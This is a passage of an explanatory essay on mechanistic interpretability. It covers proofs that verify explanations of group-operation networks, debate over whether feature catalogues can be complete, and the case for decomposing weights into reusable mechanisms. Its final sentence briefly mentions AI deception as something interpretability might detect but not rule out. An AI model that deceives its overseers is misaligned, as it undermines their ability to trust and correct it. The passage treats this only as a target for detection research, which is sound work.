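Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. Two teams had published conflicting accounts of how networks learn to work out the result of doing one rearrangement of objects after another. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and that explains what each had seen.

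Researchers tested an explanation by building an idealised network that followed it exactly, then calculating how far the real network could differ. If the idealised network scores the right answer 5 logits above any other, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must also give the right answer. For 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy in 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. One of the older explanations guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network.

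Interventions had been less informative. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions used to support that older explanation on a network where it could not be true, the results still seemed to support it. A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, since the fault may lie in how someone turned the explanation into a proof. However, many of the networks without a good guarantee departed from the new explanation in identifiable ways.

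This work shows that a rule can be faithful enough to support a guarantee, at least in a small network with an exactly defined task. But nobody can define the right answer for most of what a language model does. One could instead try to prove that a rule set stays close to the model's own outputs, but the leftover errors could build up over many more layers.

### Can a list of features be complete?

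Many features are directions in activation space, and few researchers dispute this. The strong feature hypothesis goes further. It holds that everything a network represents is such a direction, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand by itself. If so, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation. Critics, including some who work on sparse autoencoders, have several reasons to doubt it:

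1. Concepts do not divide into a fixed stock of simple ones.
2. Some quantities in a computation have no meaning outside it.
3. A system can act on knowledge that it does not represent anywhere.

The first premise is plausible but contested. It is unclear whether "dog" is one concept or a combination of breeds. A model might represent coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, while a larger dictionary lists the nine combinations, such as "red circle". That dictionary would be more detailed but further from how the model works. Defenders can reply that the way the network uses its directions determines which division is right, even if the dictionary gets it wrong.

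A loop counter in a computer program illustrates the second premise. It matters to the program but corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so nobody could identify it from a list of texts on which its value is high. Transformers might contain similar quantities, though nobody knows how common they are. This premise counts against studying features one at a time, but a rule could still include such a quantity if it also described what the quantity does.

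Critics support the third premise with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that some knowledge is tacit. A chess player may recall the rule for moving a knight, but applying it takes further abilities, and at some point the player must be able to act without recalling another rule. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search favoured it, without representing the reasons anywhere.

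AlphaZero's search is weaker evidence against rule sets than against catalogues of features, because it is a procedure that programmers wrote and anyone can read. A network could likewise carry out a rule through its weights without having a feature that represents the rule. The argument counts against rule sets only with a stronger premise, that some behaviour comes from a complicated disposition that cannot be broken down further. That premise is contested, and nobody has shown it is true of language models.

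### The case for reusable parts

The opposing case starts from the weights instead of a list of features. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input. For example, a ReLU neuron's outgoing weights have no effect when the neuron is inactive, and weights that read a direction have no effect when the activations have no component along it. Weights that are repeatedly needed together may belong to one mechanism, which researchers can then study separately.

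Each step is open to question. The examples show that some weights are unused on some inputs, but in practice "unused" often means "has little effect", and many small effects can add up. Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that a network could not be decomposed at all if it did not have distinct parts for different inputs. This explains why the method needs the assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true. They acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

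Sparse use also does not imply reuse, because a lookup table uses only one entry at a time. A model's limited size is a separate reason to expect reuse. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has 67 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, which can form about 127 trillion three-token sequences. It cannot have separate weights for each sequence, so its weights must serve many texts. But this reuse does not guarantee that the weights divide into distinct parts. Ramsey, Stich and Garon also started from weights that serve many purposes at once, and they concluded that a network's beliefs are not distinct parts of it.

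The case for dividing a network's parameters into parts requires that the network use few of its mechanisms at a time and reuse them on other inputs. Even then, a person might not be able to state briefly the condition under which a part is used.

How complete a description must be depends on its purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring it to hold for the parts people will realistically want to remove, on the inputs where they will want to remove them. A partial list of a model's mechanisms could help someone look for signs of deception, but ruling out deception would also require showing that the unexplained part of the model cannot produce it.
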